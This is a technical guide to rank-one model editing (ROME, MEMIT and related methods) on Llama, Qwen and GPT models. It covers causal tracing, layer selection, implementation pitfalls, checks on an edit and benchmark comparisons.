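| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 83.6% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.6% | −0.1% |

These numbers conflict with the restoration test. Restoring early attention in Qwen helps a great deal, but severing it barely reduces the effect. Severing the MLP removes most of the effect in every model. Choe and colleagues' explanation is that if one attention layer is blocked, the same information can reach the token through another, whereas an MLP works on each token alone and has no such alternative route.

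Choe and colleagues therefore added a knockout test, which sets a module's output at the last subject token to zero in five consecutive layers. They then measured what share of the model's 50 most likely tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Knocking out early MLPs lowered this share sharply in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B. In the two Qwen-based models, knocking out early attention lowered it sharply as well. They trust this result over that of the severing test and conclude that Qwen-based models rely more on early attention than on MLPs.

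The evidence for that conclusion is uneven. The four models in the table have only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The "DeepSeek" model is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its larger R1 model, so it shares Qwen's architecture and its agreement with Qwen is unsurprising. A distilled LLaMA model in the same DeepSeek series behaves like LLaMA. The larger models mostly behave like others in their families, with some exceptions. GPT-2 Large shows a strong contribution from early attention. LLaMA-3.2-3B shows no such contribution in the restoration test but depends on early attention in the knockout test. The 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model gives inconsistent results, and the 14-billion-parameter one depends on both modules.

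Choe and colleagues also looked for a cause of this pattern. They suspected that subjects made of several tokens might need more attention, but the pattern persisted with 100 single-token subjects. Hidden size, number of attention heads, attention type and vocabulary size didn't explain it either. For example, LLaMA and Qwen both use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, but the effects appear in different places in the two models.

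### Whether to edit attention in Qwen

Choe and colleagues recommend that edits to Qwen models target attention more than MLPs, but they ran no edits, and their tests can be interpreted another way. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) summarizes a common account of recall, in which early attention gathers the parts of a name at its last token, early MLPs add the model's stored information about the subject, and later attention extracts the answer.

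If Qwen works this way, the results of all three tests are consistent. Restoring early attention restores a clean copy of the name, which the MLPs can use to recall the fact. Once the name is in place, severing attention has little effect, but severing the MLPs prevents recall. Knocking out early attention from the start leaves the MLPs with an incomplete name. The explanation also covers single-token subjects, because a token attends to itself, so the restored output can contain clean information about it. Choe and colleagues did not test this inference. If it is right, the MLP is still the natural place to edit.

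Two studies of Qwen2.5-7B support keeping the MLP as the edit target. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo found that early MLPs had the largest effect in this model and early attention had a smaller one. When they split the facts into thirds by the model's confidence, the effect peaked in the same region for the most and least confident thirds, but the peak was higher for the most confident (77.0% of the lost probability recovered, against 72.0%).

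Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, traced the same model with 1,000 prompts. Attention had strong effects in about layers 1 to 5, and the MLPs had strong effects in the middle layers. They summed each module's effects over all layers and assigned attention a share of 0.3 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.1 in Mistral-7B. Their method, IntAttn-Edit, treats the attention output matrix as a second key-value memory. It computes MEMIT-style updates for the attention and MLP matrices and scales each update by its module's share. In Qwen it edits the MLPs in layers 4 to 8 and attention in layers 2 to 4.

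The gains over MEMIT, which edits only MLPs, were modest:

| Model and dataset | Facts edited | MEMIT | IntAttn-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, zsRE | 100 | 95.43 | 96.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, zsRE | 500 | 91.06 | 92.10 |
| Mistral-7B, zsRE | 500 | 83.58 | 86.15 |
| Mistral-7B, WikiData counterfact | 500 | 72.16 | 77.81 |

The scores are percentages of successful edits. Mistral gained the most, even though tracing gave attention the smaller share there, the opposite of what we would expect if the traced share determined the benefit. Success also fell when Liu and colleagues shifted too much of the update to attention. For a single ROME edit to Qwen, early attention effects are therefore a reason to check the MLP layers carefully, but there is little evidence for editing outside the MLP.

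### Layer 1, layer 5 or neither

Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, tested every layer of Llama-3-8B instead of using tracing. At each layer, they edited 1,000 CounterFact facts one at a time, starting from the original model for each edit, and compared the layers by score $S$. Layer 1, the second layer of the model, scored best for both ROME and MEMIT, at about 94. This is far earlier than the middle layers used for GPT-2 XL.

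A similar sweep of Llama-2-7B with MEMIT also favored layer 1. A 2023 comparison of editing methods by Yunzhi Yao and colleagues instead used layer 5 for Llama-2, also counting from zero. Yoon and colleagues note the disagreement but don't explain it. Their choice of layer 1 is better supported because they tested every layer.

The sweeps by Datta and colleagues suggest that neither number is a fixed property of the model. They used the repaired version of ROME, which has averaged keys throughout, and found different best layers for different measures. On CounterFact the best layers, counting from zero, were:

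| Model | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbors | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (48 layers) | 18 | 18 | 47 | 16 |
| Llama-2-7B (32 layers) | 4 | 15 | 2 | 3 |
| Gemma3-12B (48 layers) | 35 | 40 | 0 | 11 |

Their measures are stricter than those of Yoon and colleagues. An edit scores on the first two only if the model's top prediction matches the new answer, token by token, and the overall value also includes questions that require a step of reasoning from the edited fact. For Llama-2-7B, the best overall layer was 3 on CounterFact, between the disputed choices of 1 and 5. It was 7 on zsRE and between 12 and 16 on the three other datasets. Changing the test dataset can therefore move the best layer by more than the four layers that separate the disputed choices.

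Scores often differ very little between layers. On Llama-2-7B, success on the edited prompt was 99.95% at layer 4 and 99.69% at layer 2. Success on paraphrases varied slightly more, with 81.96% at layer 15 and 80.23% at layer 6. Many layers are therefore suitable if the edit only needs to work on the edited prompt.

Choosing a layer by a single measure can be misleading. For example, the table shows that the last layer of GPT-2 XL was the best for preserving neighboring facts, but this is mostly because an edit there does very little unless the prompt ends with the subject. No attention follows the last layer, so the new value can't move from the subject to the end of the prompt.

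*LSTMem* (2026), a paper on memory for language models, reports a related tradeoff in Qwen3.5-2B. Most of that model's layers use linear attention, a form that takes less computation and does not compare every pair of tokens. The experiment compared zsRE edits in three eight-layer bands to test how storage depends on depth. Recall of the new facts improved from the shallow to the deep band, but interference with existing facts grew sharply. The middle band had the best overall score. The test used a general optimization procedure instead of ROME, so its results are more useful for deciding where to start looking in this model than for choosing the exact layer for a rank-one edit.

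### Tracing and edit success in GPT-J

Before these sweeps, Hase and colleagues had tested whether tracing predicts where an edit will succeed. They selected 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly, traced each fact, and edited it with ROME at nine layers. For each edit, they measured the increase in the new answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible increase. If tracing located the right place to edit, facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer should have been easier to edit there.

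Facts with a stronger causal tracing effect at a layer were not generally easier to edit there. At ROME's usual layer, which is 6 when counting from one, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Editing layer 6 also worked for many facts whose tracing effect peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

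Most of the 94.7% of variance that the layer explains probably comes from the last layer, where edits fail. ROME's average success was above 96% at every other tested layer, which left little variation for tracing to predict. However, Hase and colleagues also found no relationship between tracing and edit success when they scored edits on paraphrases or neighboring facts, and when they switched to GPT-2 XL or zsRE. A ceiling on one score is unlikely to explain all of these results.

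They also considered whether tracing and editing solve different problems. Tracing finds the state that helps a model recover the true answer from a noisy subject, while ROME makes the model give a false answer for a clean one. They tried four other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact, strengthening it, and forcing the model to give the true answer despite the noise. Tracing results were most clearly related to edit success for the last kind, which closely resembles tracing. Even there, tracing explained only about 3% of the variance in edit success beyond what the layer explained.

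### What tracing is still good for

Hase and colleagues did not conclude that tracing is useless. Tracing drew attention to the MLPs at the last subject token, and Meng and colleagues' editing experiments confirmed that this token is a good place to edit. Choosing a token and a module is much coarser than choosing a layer for one fact.

Single traces are also unstable. In an example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for tracing and editing models, the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris traced to layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the wording. The fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle traced to layer 18 or 14. Choosing each fact's layer from a single trace would therefore give different layers for the same fact.

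Averages over many facts do better. On zsRE, Datta and colleagues compared the layer chosen by averaged tracing with the mean result for three random layers:

| Model | Random layers | Tracing | Gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.635 | 0.694 | 0.711 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.831 | 0.855 | 0.862 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.709 | 0.751 | 0.782 |

The numbers are overall scores from 0 to 1. Three layers make a rough baseline, but tracing beat it in all three models. However, on WikiBio, a dataset of biographical sentences, editing the traced layer of Gemma3-12B produced the new text with 68.2% accuracy, compared with 85.4% for the best fixed layer.

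How well tracing works as a guide also depends on the model. Park and Jo compared it with a sweep of edits over four-layer windows in two diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of generating text from left to right. The rank correlation between tracing effects and edit success was 0.98 in LLaDA. It was only 0.33 in Dream, which started from the weights of Qwen2.5, because edits still worked well in layers where the tracing effect had declined. Two other localization methods agreed closely with tracing in Dream, so a tracing error probably doesn't explain the low correlation. Park and Jo chose their layers by measuring edit success directly.

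### Late and redundant recall

Recent studies of Llama and Qwen suggest that recall of a fact is spread across multiple layers. This fits with how well edits work in different layers, which would be strange if the model recalled each fact in only one.

Hochman and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 2,000 CounterFact prompts each. They froze the subject's representation at some layer, copying it unchanged into all later layers, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still gave the right answer. After that layer, the subject's tokens need no further processing for that fact. On average, it was layer 4.61 in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen.

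Next they searched for the smallest set of layers that could do this. They passed the subject through selected layers only and gave the skipped ones the representation of a different subject. The sets contained several layers, and 33.1% of those in Llama and 78.6% of those in Qwen had a gap of at least one layer. When they continued the search into deeper layers, they found a second working set for 80.1% of facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These second sets were longer and ended around layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. It is unclear whether the models use them in normal operation or only when an experimenter blocks the first set.

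*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) adds that the same fact can depend on different parameters in different tasks. Editing a layer may therefore work for sentence completion but work less well when a user asks for the fact in another way.

Results on "late" recall seem to point to different layers. *MechLens* (Gao, 2026) converted the residual stream at each layer into word predictions and recorded when the first token of the correct answer entered the top ten. Across models from five families, between 26.8% and 93.4% of correct answers did not enter the top ten before the final layer, including 85.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 70% for Llama-3.1-8B.

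A model can gather the information for an answer early and turn it into a word much later. Gao measured when the answer becomes readable as a word, while Hochman and colleagues measured when the subject's representation contains enough for later layers to find the answer. Gao also notes that earlier work on recall predicts such a delay, because late attention has to move the information to the end of the prompt. So an answer that becomes readable late doesn't mean that the final layer stores the fact, or that ROME should edit that layer.

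### Why an edit can work where the fact is not stored

ROME does not require the old answer to be stored in the matrix it edits. The gradient search for $v_*$ runs the rest of the model, so it can compensate for what the other layers contribute.

Hase and colleagues suggested that an edit in one layer can override information that the model accumulates in others. In their view, many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to do so. Hochman and colleagues propose a more specific explanation, that recall takes several steps and an edit succeeds if it changes a step the model needs, even if the knowledge comes from elsewhere.

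Two more studies of edited models support the idea that edits override old answers. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) finds that ROME and MEMIT make the model attend too strongly to the edited information, which suppresses the other routes to the old answer without erasing them. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) recovers old answers from MEMIT-edited models by adding a prefix to the prompt. With the prefix, the old answer becomes likely again in the later layers, at about the same stage as in the unedited model.

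A high score at some layer shows that an edit there can control the answer on the tested prompts. The old fact may still be in the model, so someone who needs to remove information can't rely on a layer sweep to confirm that it's gone.

Redundant recall may also help explain why Yoon and colleagues found that very early layers work well in Llama. When Hochman and colleagues restored the finished subject representation only in the layers after it was complete, Llama failed to give the right answer for 44.5% of facts and Qwen for 56.05%. In those cases the model also needed the subject's representation at earlier layers. An edit in a late layer comes after some of that information has already moved to other tokens, while an edit in layer 1 can affect nearly all of it. This does not explain why layer 1 would work better than, say, layer 3.

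### A procedure for a new model

For Llama-type models, sweeping the layers with a small set of facts and then testing the best ones on a larger set is a reliable way to choose a layer with moderate compute. Datta and colleagues chose layers using about a tenth of each dataset, around 100 facts for zsRE, and tested them on the rest. For Llama-2-7B on CounterFact, the best overall layer was the same on the small set as on the full test set. For Gemma3-12B, the best layer was 9 on the small set and 11 on the test set, with overall scores of 0.736 and 0.739 respectively. Layers chosen on a different dataset came within about 0.02 of the usual accuracy on average.

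1. **Fix the layer numbering.** Yoon and colleagues count from zero and Hase and colleagues from one, so the same off-by-one risk applies as for GPT-2 XL.

2. **Choose facts that resemble the intended edits.** *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules in GPT-J and found peaks in layers 2 to 4 for formulas and descriptions but in layers 13 to 15 for concrete instances. A layer that suits CounterFact's short statements may not suit other kinds of knowledge. Set aside some facts for the final test.

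3. **Trace if there is a reason to.** About 100 facts are enough to check that the last subject token matters and to see the rough region. This is most useful for an unfamiliar architecture (Mamba and mixture-of-experts layers need adapted versions of the test). For a Llama or Qwen model it is optional, and a strong attention effect is no reason to drop the MLP from the sweep.

4. **Sweep all the layers with about 100 facts.** Edit the down-projection, one fact at a time, and estimate a separate $C$ for each layer. If that is too expensive, test every second or third layer first, but include layers 0 to 5 individually. A sweep limited to the middle of the network would have missed the best layer in Llama-3-8B.

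5. **Retest the best three or four layers with 1,000 facts.** With 100 facts, an efficacy of 95% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so small differences between layers may be chance. With 1,000 facts it falls to 0.7. Using the same facts at every layer makes the comparison more precise still.

6. **Compare the three component scores as well as $S$.** Reject a layer that gains specificity because its edits are weak. If several layers are practically tied, prefer one whose neighbors also score well, since an isolated peak is more likely to be an accident of the sample.

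7. **Repeat the small sweep after further training.** *Moir* (2026) found that the tracing peak in Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning. The best layer for editing may not move with it, but an old setting needs a new check.

The same approach works for methods that edit several layers. To choose layers for MEMIT on Gemma-2-2B, *Circuit-Diff* (2026) used causal tracing and compared eight bands of layers on the same 1,000 CounterFact facts. It chose layers 3 to 10. A band that suits MEMIT doesn't determine the best single layer for ROME, because MEMIT divides the change among all the layers in the band.

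## Running and checking the edit on a Llama-type model

After choosing one layer's down-projection, an editor follows the same steps on Llama as on GPT-2 XL: estimate the key covariance $C$, average the subject's key, search for $v_*$ and add the rank-one update. Most failures at this stage come from the code around the formula, because Meng and colleagues wrote that code for GPT-style tokenizers and weight layouts.

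### Code and settings

Two public code bases run ROME on Llama models. One is unified-model-editing, which Gupta and colleagues released with their 2024 comparison of ROME and MEMIT. For Llama-2-7B, they edit layer 5 and average the key over 50 random prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens. Yoon and colleagues used the same code on Llama-3-8B, at layer 1.

The other is EasyEdit, a toolkit that puts many editing methods behind one interface. Its *ROME* documentation page has an example that loads a configuration file, `llama-7b.yaml`, and passes prompts and new answers to an editor. If the `keep_original_weight` option there is `True`, every edit starts from the original model. If it is `False`, the edits accumulate, so the hundredth test measures a model with a hundred edits.

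The configuration file for a new model needs the names of the edited matrix, the MLP that contains it and the last layer. The `mom2_adjustment` setting is also worth checking, because if it is off, the code uses the identity matrix in place of $C$ without warning.

### The size and cost of the covariance

$C$ has one row and one column for each key coordinate, so its size grows with the square of the key's width:

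| Model | Key width | Size of $C$ in 32-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 6,400 | 0.16 GB |
| Llama-2-7B | 11,008 | 0.48 GB |
| Llama-3-8B | 14,336 | 0.82 GB |
| GPT-J | 16,384 | 1.07 GB |

The key is four times as wide as the residual stream in GPT models but not in the Llama models here, so code that assumes a factor of four will allocate a matrix of the wrong size. The time to invert $C$ grows roughly with the cube of the key's width, so inversion takes about 11 times as long for Llama-3-8B as for GPT-2 XL, but the code does this once per layer and reuses the result.

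Collecting the keys takes much longer. The usual setting is 100,000 samples, and each sample in the code is a Wikipedia text that yields hundreds of keys. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) puts the original total for MEMIT at about 44 million keys per layer. Collecting them on one 48 GB GPU took 1.5 hours per layer for GPT-2 XL, 6 for GPT-J and 8 for Llama-2-7B.

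Far fewer keys are enough, but the sample needs at least as many independent keys as a key has coordinates. $C$ is a sum of terms $kk^\top$, and each term can raise its rank by at most one. With fewer independent keys, the sample misses some directions and $C$ has no inverse. Just above the minimum, the inverse exists but is very large in directions that the sample barely covers. The formula then puts little penalty on changes in those directions, although ordinary text may use them.

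A sample of 11,008 tokens may also contain fewer than 11,008 independent keys. For example, in a model with a start-of-text marker, the marker's key is the same in every text because nothing comes before it. Gupta, Lu and their coauthors found that the minimum sample sometimes gave a matrix that could not be inverted, especially for Llama-2-7B.

They then measured how edit quality depends on the sample, with 1,000 single CounterFact edits to Llama-2-7B, each spread over several layers:

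| Keys per layer | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,008 (the key width) | 51.2 | 49.5 | 50.2 |
| 22,016 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 49.5 |
| 110,080 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 56.7 |
| about 44 million | 99.5 | 98.5 | 59.0 |

In the first row, all three scores are near 50, about what random choice between the two answers would give. Doubling the sample fully restores efficacy, but specificity is still more than two points short of the full value at ten times the width. Someone who checks only efficacy would therefore stop increasing the sample too early.

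The paper's recommended sample size is ten times the key width, or 143,360 tokens for Llama-3-8B, which would take a few minutes to process. Its experiments did not cover repeated edits to one model or effects on the model's general abilities, so a larger sample is a reasonable precaution if time allows. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used about 5 million keys per layer from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Its models fill in masked words, and estimating $C$ on masked text instead of clean text improved success on paraphrases by 2.6 percentage points. The sample should resemble the text the model will process after the edit.

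### Finding the last subject token

ROME reads the key and writes the new value at the subject's last token, whose position depends on the tokenizer. Llama-2 splits "Hawaii" into two tokens but "hawaii" into four. The last token may be a single letter, which is fine because attention has already brought in the rest of the name by then. But a position computed with GPT-2's tokenizer is unreliable for Llama.

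The automatic start-of-text marker shifts every later token by one position, so an index computed without it points to the token before the right one. Code that tokenizes the prefix, subject and remainder separately can also count a marker for each part instead of one for the whole prompt. The safest approach is to tokenize the whole prompt once, find the subject by its character positions, and print the selected token to check it.

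The marker can also get into the new answer. To train on an answer of several tokens, the code appends all but the last of them to the prompt. If the tokenizer puts a marker before "German", the answer has two tokens, and the code adds the marker to the end of the prompt. Lut-hub (2024), in *Suggestions for PMET Method on Llama*, reported this bug in EasyEdit's version of PMET, a related editing method. At the start of the search, the average probability of "German" was 0.00002 in PMET and 0.002 in MEMIT, whose code removes the marker. After three steps, it was 0.001 in PMET and 0.08 in MEMIT. The methods differ in other ways too, so the marker may not explain the whole gap. Tokenizing the answer with `add_special_tokens=False` keeps the marker out.

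Padding can also make the positions wrong. The ROME code counts the real tokens in each prompt and assumes they come first, so padding has to go on the right. Many Llama setups pad on the left for text generation, which makes the code apply the loss to the wrong tokens.

### Low precision and transposed weights

Llama models usually come with 16-bit weights, often in bfloat16. A rank-one update spreads a small change over the whole matrix, and rounding can erase much of it. Near 0.02, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so adding less than 0.00006 to a weight of that size may leave it unchanged. The other common 16-bit format, float16, spaces numbers eight times more finely in that range, but its largest number is 65,504, so a key coordinate of 256 overflows when the code squares it for $C$.

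It is therefore best to compute the keys, $C$, its inverse and $\Delta$ in 32-bit precision, add $\Delta$ to a 32-bit copy of $W$, and round only once, at the end. For Llama-3-8B, the copy takes about 0.23 GB. If the rounded matrix no longer returns $v_*$, the model can run in 32-bit precision instead. Rounding to 8-bit or 4-bit weights is coarser still, so the editor should change the original weights, then quantize them and repeat the tests.

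The common GPT-2 implementation stores the down-projection with inputs as rows and outputs as columns, 6,400 by 1,600. Llama implementations store it with outputs as rows and inputs as columns, 4,096 by 11,008 in Llama-2-7B. ROME code typically compares the shape of the update with that of the weight and transposes the update if they don't match. This works unless the matrix is square, like the attention output matrix in Llama-2-7B. Both orientations then fit, so a wrong one raises no error.

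### The key mismatch and its repair

The original ROME code mixes the averaged key $k_*$ with the key of the bare prompt, $k_b$, the inconsistency behind the collapses that Yang and colleagues studied. According to *Rebuilding ROME*, the code computes

$$\Delta_{code} = \frac{(v_* - Wk_b)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_b}$$

where the derivation has $k_*$ throughout. The update becomes enormous when the denominator is close to zero.

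Multiplying $\Delta_{code}$ by $k_b$ gives exactly $v_* - Wk_b$, so the edited matrix returns $v_*$ for the bare prompt however large the update is. A test on that prompt alone can therefore pass even when the edit has ruined the model for everything else. In Llama-2-7B, the average denominator was about 260 times smaller for damaging facts than for ordinary ones, so a token that should receive 1% of the intended change would receive roughly 260% of it.

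The effect on Llama-2-7B is as severe as on the GPT models. The table gives perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. The two columns on the right show the worst result among the facts that cause collapse:

| Model | Unedited | Original code | Averaged key throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8 | 26,085 | 70.7 |
| GPT-J | 49.0 | 25,909 | 51.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 33.2 | 10,575 | 33.2 |

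The facts that trigger collapse differ between models. In the GPT models, these facts nearly always have a single-token subject at the start of the prompt, a position that Llama's start-of-text marker already fills. Without the marker, even the least damaging such edit to Llama-2-7B gave a perplexity above 16,000. Qwen's tokenizers add no marker by default, so subjects at the start of a prompt are worth testing separately on Qwen models. The edits that collapsed Llama-2 left GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b almost unharmed, so a list of dangerous facts from one model can't be relied on for another.

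The repaired method is called C-ROME in Yang and colleagues' paper and r-ROME in *Rebuilding ROME*. The notes published with the *Rebuilding ROME* code point to two files: `compute_u.py`, which averages the key over the prefixes, and `compute_v.py`, which reads a second key from the bare prompt. The repair uses the averaged key, and the output that $W$ gives for it, in `compute_v.py` as well.

On 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J, the repair raised specificity from 75.8 to 80.6. When the same edits accumulated in one model, it raised the overall score from 57.5 to 80.2. The averaged key is the better default because the alternative repair, which uses the bare key throughout, does worse on paraphrases. On GPT-2 XL, generalization was 88.7 with the bare key and 95.8 with averaged keys.

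Whether an installation has the repair depends on its EasyEdit version. In *Incorporating Corrected Implementation of ROME in EasyEdit*, Akshat, one of the r-ROME developers, asked the maintainers to add it, and they agreed. In November 2024, EasyEdit also announced fixes to computation bugs in its ROME and MEMIT code, along with corrected benchmark results. Llama scores from older versions may therefore be unreliable. Gupta and colleagues used r-ROME for the Llama-2 edits in their 2024 comparison.

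### Checking the edit

The checks below start with the cheapest. Each one assumes that the earlier ones have passed.

1. **Does $\hat W k_*$ equal $v_*$?** Record the input to `down_proj` at the subject's last token after each prefix, average these inputs, and multiply by the edited matrix. In 32-bit precision the result should match $v_*$ almost perfectly. The key has to come from the running model, because the formula satisfies its own constraint for whatever vector the code used.

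If the bare key gives $v_*$ and the averaged key doesn't, the code has the key mismatch. If the match disappears when the weights are converted back to 16 bits, rounding is the cause. Otherwise the likely errors are a wrong token position or a key that isn't the gated product. This check can't detect a bad $C$, because the constraint holds for any invertible $C$.

2. **Is the size of the update normal?** There is no universal threshold, so run about 100 ordinary edits at the same layer and compare. In *Rebuilding ROME*, the damaging edits to GPT-J formed a separate group with far larger norms. The norm of $\Delta$ is

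   $$\|\Delta\| = \frac{\|v_* - Wk_*\|\;\|C^{-1}k_*\|}{|k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*|}$$

Printing the factors separately shows which one is unusual. A tiny denominator in the code's output suggests mismatched keys. If the first factor is large, the search moved $v_*$ too far from the original output, and a stronger penalty or a tighter cap on its length may help. If all the edits are large, $C$ may be poorly estimated, and estimating it again from more text may help.

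3. **Are the new answer, a paraphrase and a neighboring fact right?** Test them in that order.

If the edited model doesn't give the new answer, the first thing to check is that answer's probability at the end of the search for $v_*$. A low probability means the search failed, perhaps because of a marker in the answer, a wrong position, too few steps or too tight a cap. If the probability was high, the next check is to run the test prompt with one of the random prefixes in front of it. If the edit works only with the prefix, the key computed without a prefix is too far from the average key.

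If the edit fails only on the paraphrase, the paraphrase's key is probably too different from $k_*$. In GPT-J, He and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between the subject's keys in original and reworded prompts fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25, so an earlier layer is worth trying. The paraphrase must also name the subject. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post about tests on GPT-2 and GPT-J, reports that the model behaves as if unedited when the prompt lacks the subject's tokens.

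If the edited model gets a neighboring fact wrong when the prompt doesn't mention the edited subject, the neighbor's key overlaps too much with the edited subject's key. This suggests that $C$ is missing or poorly estimated, or that the layer is unsuitable. If the model gets the fact wrong only when the edited subject appears earlier in the text, attention is a more likely cause. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) traces such errors to excessive attention to the edited hidden state, which a better $C$ would not fix.

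4. **Has perplexity moved?** Measure it on the same ordinary text before and after the edit. Across Yang and colleagues' 1,000 ordinary edits to Llama-2-7B with consistent keys, it never rose above 33.6, from 33.2 before. A rise of several percent after a single edit is therefore a warning, even if the facts in the third check came out right. The most likely causes are too small a sample for $C$ and earlier edits still present in the weights. To separate them, restore the original matrix and measure again: if perplexity is still high, the restored copy already contained an edit. It also helps to read a few generated passages, because a collapsed model often repeats one word.

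## How well the edits work on Llama, Qwen and other dense models

A single ROME edit works about as well on Llama-2 and Llama-3 as on the GPT models Meng and colleagues designed the method for. Differences are larger when many edits accumulate in one model. Llama-3 can then do much worse than GPT-J, but the gap depends on the editing method, its settings and the scoring rule, and the results below don't link it to the gated MLP. All the models in this section are dense, meaning every token passes through the same MLP in each layer.

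### Single edits

Gupta and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B with the same code, and Yoon and colleagues later used that code on Llama-3-8B. Both groups made 1,000 CounterFact edits, each on an unedited copy of the model. MEMIT changed only one layer, so it can be compared directly with ROME. Layer numbers start at zero.

| Model | Layer | Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Score |
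|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 17 | ROME | 100.0 | 97.90 | 75.31 | 89.57 |
| GPT-2 XL | 17 | MEMIT | 100.0 | 97.85 | 75.21 | 89.51 |
| GPT-J | 5 | ROME | 100.0 | 97.25 | 81.94 | 92.34 |
| GPT-J | 5 | MEMIT | 100.0 | 97.05 | 82.06 | 92.34 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5 | ROME | 100.0 | 96.70 | 80.79 | 91.69 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5 | MEMIT | 99.6 | 91.70 | 82.83 | 90.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | ROME | 100.0 | 98.05 | 85.73 | 94.15 |
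| Llama-3-8B | 1 | MEMIT | 100.0 | 98.05 | 85.61 | 94.10 |

Llama-3 looks like the easiest of the four models to edit, but most of its lead over GPT-2 XL exists before any edit. Unedited Llama-3 has a specificity of about 89.5, compared with about 78.1 for unedited GPT-2 XL, because it gets more of the neighboring facts right. If ROME had left those facts unchanged, the overall scores would have been 95.6 for Llama-3 and 90.9 for GPT-2 XL. The actual scores are 1.5 and 1.3 points lower, and the shortfall for GPT-J is about half a point. The unedited values come from other samples of CounterFact, so differences of a few tenths mean little, but the edits seem to do roughly equal damage in Llama-3 and GPT-2 XL.

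The 2.5-point gap between Llama-2 and Llama-3 reflects both the difference between the models and how the edited layer was chosen. Yoon and colleagues chose layer 1 for Llama-3 after testing every layer, while Gupta and colleagues copied layer 5 for Llama-2 from earlier work. Copied settings may also explain why Llama-2 is the only model on which MEMIT generalizes less well than ROME. MEMIT has a preservation weight $\lambda$ that ROME lacks, and setting it too high for Llama-2 would produce the weaker edits and slightly better specificity shown in the table.

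Under Datta and colleagues' stricter top-prediction test, success on paraphrases in Llama-2-7B was only 80 to 82%, against 96.7% in the table.

Neither Gupta's nor Yoon's group tested Qwen, Mistral or Gemma. Datta and colleagues applied ROME to Gemma3-12B, and the IntAttn-Edit study applied MEMIT to Mistral-7B, but their measures don't fit in the table. Results for Qwen2.5 come from batches and long sequences of edits.

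### Thousands of edits in one model

In sequential editing, each update starts from the weights left by the previous one. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) edited 2,000 facts into each of three models this way, 100 at a time for the methods that allow batches. Their method, AlphaEdit, is a variant of MEMIT that restricts each update to directions in which keys from ordinary text have almost no component. MEMIT and AlphaEdit edited layers 4 to 8 in Llama-3-8B, 3 to 8 in GPT-J and 13 to 17 in GPT-2 XL.

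The overall scores in the table come from *DOW-KE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which copied these baselines and computed the harmonic means. Its table therefore does not independently confirm the baseline results.

| Model | Method | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact specificity | CounterFact score | zsRE efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | ROME | 64.4 | 49.4 | 57.7 | 2.0 |
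| GPT-J | ROME | 57.5 | 52.1 | 54.5 | 56.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 54.6 | 52.7 | 52.8 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 65.7 | 51.6 | 59.9 | 34.6 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.6 | 63.6 | 82.6 | 94.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 94.7 | 60.5 | 77.4 | 79.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 67.9 | 84.6 | 94.5 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 75.5 | 89.2 | 99.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 99.5 | 66.4 | 83.9 | 94.8 |

ROME fails on Llama-3 and both GPT models. CounterFact compares two answers, so a model that has lost its knowledge still scores about 50. Llama-3's score of 64.4, the highest of the three, is therefore not evidence that it withstands the edits. Llama-3 scores lowest on zsRE, which requires the tokens of the new answer to be the model's top predictions. It falls from 37.0% before any edit to 2.0%, while both GPT models stay near 50%.

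ROME's failure may be partly due to the key mismatch in its original code. Fang and colleagues ran all the baselines with the original papers' code, so their ROME results include this error. After *Rebuilding ROME* fixed it, GPT-J degraded much less as edits accumulated.

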